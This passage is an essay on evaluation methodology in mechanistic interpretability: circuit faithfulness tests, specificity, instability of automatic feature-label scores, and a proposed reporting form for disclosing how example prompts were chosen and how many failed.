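To interpret a faithfulness score such as 87%, a reader also needs to know how random circuits score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones at each of several sizes. For a circuit to pass, its probability of beating a random one had to be significantly above 90%, which in their one-sided test at the 5% level means beating at least 96 of the 100.

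The name circuit and a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year both passed easily. They were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller models, one for induction and one for completing Python documentation, beat random circuits of up to 30% of their models' size.

Shi and colleagues also set three stricter tests. First, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it. Second, when the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. Third, every connection in the circuit should matter. Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into models passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the second and third, and the documentation circuit passed only the third. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about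 20% of the name circuit's connections, or about half of the year circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

Removing a circuit is a poor test by itself. In one experiment, removing the name circuit by replacing its activations with ones from altered prompts damaged the model's behaviour more than removing the entire model in the same way. The effect disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero instead. These results are evidence that the published circuits are far from random, but not that they contain everything relevant and nothing else.

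### Circuits shared by unrelated tasks

A circuit can outperform random circuits just because it contains parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in five models on addition, logic, the name task and three kinds of multiple-choice question. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units that seemed to matter most. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected on at least half of the prompts.

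Their measure of consistency, called reuse, is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 50 units and the task's circuit includes 44 of them, reuse is 88%. For specificity, they ablated circuits and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts:

specificity gap = (fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits).

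They used two fast methods to find circuits, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units in the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole layers of neurons | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of large components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results to neurons.

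Whole layers of neurons account for much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits found with EAP-IG shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole layers of neurons. Ablating an entire layer would probably harm almost any task, so the overlap is less of a problem for circuits made only of attention heads, such as the original name circuit. It is a serious problem for anyone who takes shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

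The search method also had a large effect on the circuits found. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. A study that reports only one method's circuit can't show how much of that circuit depends on the method.

### When a score becomes a target

Researchers can raise every kind of coverage without understanding the model any better. They can raise prompt coverage by narrowing the population of prompts, component coverage by writing vaguer labels, and computation coverage by enlarging the circuit. A circuit with high faithfulness may also merge two mechanisms that operate on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say they don't treat their scores as "fundamental quantities to be optimized", and use them mainly to compare versions of their method and flag prompts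 where it performs poorly.

A benchmark makes it more tempting to optimise for the score, but good design can limit the harm this does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores methods for finding circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, so nobody can win by picking a convenient size. It also separates two goals that researchers often confuse, with one score for how well the circuits perform the task and another for how far they depart from the full model's behaviour. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 improves the first score but worsens the second, because it performs better than the model it should describe.

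Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set, and warn that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". The private set for the name task uses new names and objects, but these alone don't test new sentence patterns. They also trained a model with a known circuit, so they can check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

Researchers can also choose which measure to report. In a later comment on causal scrubbing, one of its developers suggested that few people had adopted it partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with decent success on very small models. If researchers drop measures that give low scores, the published scores will be too high even if every calculation is correct. Preregistering the measure would help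 prevent this.

### Scores and human understanding

An attribution graph's completeness and replacement scores depend only on its connections, so randomly shuffling the labels would not change them. Neither score measures whether the labels are right or whether a reader understands them. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the supernodes make sense.

Gross and colleagues come closer to measuring understanding. They count the dimensions of the model's behaviour that a proof leaves unexplained. For the largest-number task, the count falls from about a billion for a proof that runs the model on every input to about 8,000 for one that uses the full explanation. But the count measures how much an explanation compresses the model, and a computer could use a highly compressed explanation that no person could follow.

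A more direct test would ask people to predict the results of interventions on held-out prompts. Some would see the correct labels, some shuffled labels, and some only the prompts. If the people with correct labels did no better than the others, the labels would not have helped them predict the results. Karvonen and colleagues ran a related test with language models as the readers and found no benefit from the interpretability tools, but they did not test human readers or circuit diagrams.

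## Writing up a hand-picked finding

Researchers writing up a mechanism already know where their prompts came from, how many they tried, and how many failed, which is most of what a reader needs to judge the mechanism. They often leave this information out of the paper, and two of the main checklists for authors don't include it.

### Existing checklists

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language processing, has a similar checklist. Both organisations ask authors about limitations, statistics, code and computing resources, but not about how they chose the examples they display.

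ACL Rolling Review comes closest to covering hand-picked findings, because it asks authors to make clear whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. Authors therefore have to disclose that they reported the best of five training runs, but they can show the best of 50 attribution graphs without saying so. NeurIPS asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more computing than the reported experiments did, but authors can answer yes without reporting how many prompts failed. It also asks whether the claims match how far the results can be expected to generalise, which readers can't check without knowing where the examples came from.

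*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 about how researchers evaluate language technology. It sorts the problems into 22 recurring concerns and looks for each one in the ACL and NeurIPS checklists. The ACL checklist covers eight, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six of those eight. These counts are generous, since an item had to address only part of a concern to count.

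One of the 14 concerns missing from both is whether researchers should test models on random examples or on deliberately difficult ones. Dhar and colleagues' own checklist includes this concern and asks authors to explain why the kind of example they chose suits the purpose. That item wouldn't cover a hand-picked figure, because it applies to the data used to score a model.

### Scores for automatic labels

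Authors can also select on the result when they report a score instead of an example. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic feature labels, which one language model writes and another scores. Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoders, the networks they train to find features.

The study covered two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. The researchers varied one choice at a time:

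- the collection of texts (four, ranging from general web text to computer code)
- the random draw of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most (five draws)
- the model that wrote the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of sparse autoencoder (three)

They used four kinds of score. Simulation, a method from Bills and colleagues, predicts activations from the description. In detection, a model separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that fit the description. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express the described concept.

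The table shows how much of the variation came from each choice, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| Score | Text collection | Random draw | Describing model | Wording | Type of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
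| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

These are the full results; some percentages in the paper's main text differ. The type of autoencoder, which is usually what researchers want to compare, mattered least in every row except detection on Apertus-8B. If two papers report different scores for two autoencoders, the difference could easily come from the texts. The percentages are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of choices.

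Some variation between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, and specialised features are less likely to explain that.

The effect of the random draw is harder to defend. For one feature, five draws led to almost identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Researchers therefore can't spot unstable scores by checking whether the descriptions agree.

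van der Ben and colleagues conclude that average scores look stable while the scores of individual features change. That is true of detection in Pythia-160M, where the average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. But the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Drawing texts separately for each feature should hardly move an average over more than 200 features, so something else that affected whole runs probably changed too. The 50% in the table may therefore overstate how much the choice of texts matters.

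The researchers propose a stability check, in which others repeat an evaluation several times and change only one thing, preferably the random draw. They then calculate the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

If scores have a variance of 3 between features and 1 between runs of the same feature, the ICC is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A value below 0.5 fails the check. For simulation, the ICC was about zero across draws in both models, but 0.86 and 0.93 across paraphrases.

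The check also compares the top-scoring features from each run, which should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This threshold is very low, because two lists of ten from 250 features would pass if they shared one feature. Across draws, the top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about as much as random lists would. An author who displays "the ten most interpretable features" may therefore be showing features that ranked highest by chance in one draw.

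Finally, van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to report five things:

- the text collection, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating texts and how the authors selected them
- the number of random draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the describing model
- at least one measure of stability

This is a useful minimum, but it omits the scoring model, which the researchers kept the same throughout, and the number of features that dropped out. Requiring ten activating texts per feature would have removed about half of the Apertus-8B features in one of their experiments, and an author could complete all five items without mentioning such a loss.

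### Claims about other models

An author who has studied one model also has to decide what to claim about others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", ways a mechanism in one model could match one in another. Trott tried the idea on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes, with each size trained from nine random starting points.

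| Axis | What has to match | Result for these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the components do | Not tested |
| Position | Their layer, or their relative depth in the model | Limited agreement |
| Development | When they appear during training | Strong agreement |
| Relations | How they interact with other components | Not tested |
| Configuration | Their place or shape in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

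The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in models of every size, but their positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the starting point. Trott thinks two mechanisms must at least share a function to count as the same, but measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected predictions.

An author could report all this in three sentences: "We found this attention pattern in 36 models. It appeared at a similar point in training but in different layers. We did not test function, relations or configuration." Trott argues that a study need not address every axis, and need not generalise at all if it is meant to describe only one model. An untested axis is therefore acceptable if readers can see that it is untested.

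### A short reporting form

The nine lines below would give readers most of what the conference checklists leave out. Several adapt items that doctors use for case reports or researchers put in preregistrations.

| Line | What to write | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kind of claim | Existence, prevalence or general mechanism, plus any axes tested in other models | Evidence that is sufficient for one kind of claim may be useless for another |
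| 2. Prompt population | The set of inputs that the claim covers | Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later failure counts against the claim |
| 3. Source of the prompts | Whether the researchers wrote them, searched for them or drew them at random | Success on prompts written to work is weak evidence about ordinary prompts |
| 4. Number tried | Every prompt analysed, including pilots | One success in two attempts suggests a much commoner mechanism than one in fifty |
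| 5. Number failed, and why | Separate counts for an absent mechanism, an unreadable result and an excluded prompt | An unreadable graph is not evidence that the mechanism is absent |
| 6. Rule for success | The rule, who applied it, and whether they knew the expected answer | A judge without a rule can stretch the definition of success |
| 7. Choices fixed in advance | Prompts, labels, settings and thresholds, with any dated record | Readers can see which choices could have depended on the results |
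| 8. Held-out test | The result on prompts that played no part in finding the mechanism | An explanation may fit only the prompts that suggested it |
| 9. Random examples | A few cases drawn at random from those in line 4, beside the chosen one | Readers can compare the best case with ordinary ones |

"None" and "unknown" are acceptable answers on any line. An author who kept no record of failed prompts should write "unknown" in line 5, because readers could take a missing line to mean that no prompts failed.

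### The form applied to the Dallas prompt

Here is the form for Lindsey and colleagues' finding about the Dallas prompt. The blanks mark information that the researchers did not publish.

| Line | Published information |
|---|---|
| 1. Kind of claim | Existence. Axes tested in other models: *blank* |
| 2. Prompt population | *Blank* |
| 3. Source of the prompts | The team chose it from the prompts that gave "satisfying insight". How they came to try it: *blank* |
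| 4. Number tried | *Blank* |
| 5. Number failed, and why | Roughly three-quarters of prompts on all subjects gave no satisfying insight. Number for questions about capitals: *blank* |
| 6. Rule for success | For the graph: *blank*. For the swap: the model names the capital of the substituted state |
| 7. Choices fixed in advance | Labels and groupings, before the interventions. No formal preregistration |
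| 8. Held-out test | Several swaps on the same prompt. Held-out prompts: *blank* |
| 9. Random examples | *Blank* |

The blanks barely weaken the existence claim, which depends on the swap, but they greatly weaken any broader claim. Patel and colleagues' retest provides the information for lines 4 and 5, but only for a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

An author could word the finding in three ways.

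An example of an existence claim is "On this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an internal representation of Texas to help it answer 'Austin'." The published record supports this claim. The word "help" is accurate because the graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Nobody has published a count that would support a prevalence claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state on most questions about the capital of the state containing a given city." Published evidence does support a narrower claim about Gemma-2-2B, which had suitable features for the intermediate state or country on 99 of 100 questions built from one template.

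The broadest claim describes a general mechanism: "Language models answer two-step questions by working out the intermediate step first." The evidence is far too narrow to support this, because researchers have tested only questions about capitals in two models. The claim covers any language model and other two-step questions, such as who directed the film that won a certain prize. To support it, researchers would need to sample two-step questions on many subjects and run a functional test in several families of models.

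### Time and incentives

Lines 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 take a few minutes each, because the researchers already know the answers. Lines 4 and 5 are just as quick if software logs every prompt, but researchers who kept no log may not be able to reconstruct the numbers months later. Reading five random attribution graphs for line 9 would take five to ten hours.

The held-out test varies most in the time it takes. On an open model, a researcher can often rerun an intervention on 50 new prompts in an afternoon. Reading 100 new attribution graphs by hand would take about two and a half to five weeks of full-time work. For automatic labels, the experiment with five random draws took van der Ben and colleagues about six hours on Pythia-160M and four on Apertus-8B.

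Reporting failures takes time, but authors have a stronger reason to resist it. A paper that reports 12 successes in 50 attempts looks weaker than one that shows the same best example with no count. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers are less likely to report negative results and may choose unusually compelling examples of what a model can produce. So authors who voluntarily disclose their failures compete with others who don't.

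NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether authors are "careful and honest" about a paper's strengths and weaknesses. These instructions probably help only a little, because a reviewer who is unimpressed by a result of 12 out of 50 can give the paper a low score for significance without mentioning the disclosure.

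Requiring disclosure from everyone would remove most of that disadvantage. NeurIPS (2021) wanted its checklist to place "minimal burden on authors", and nine more lines would be too many for a conference where many papers have nothing to do with interpretability. A single question about how authors chose the examples they display would fit that aim. NeurIPS publishes the answers with each accepted paper, so readers could see who had declined to explain. The full form is better suited to the appendix of an interpretability paper.

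The number of attempts can be hard to define in exploratory work, because a person may glance at one graph for ten seconds and study another for a day. Counting every graph the software generates is a simple rule, though it includes some that nobody seriously examined. Even a rough count such as "between 30 and 60" is useful.

Companies may be unable to publish prompts from private conversations or security incidents, but they can still publish how many prompts they examined, how many failed, and why.
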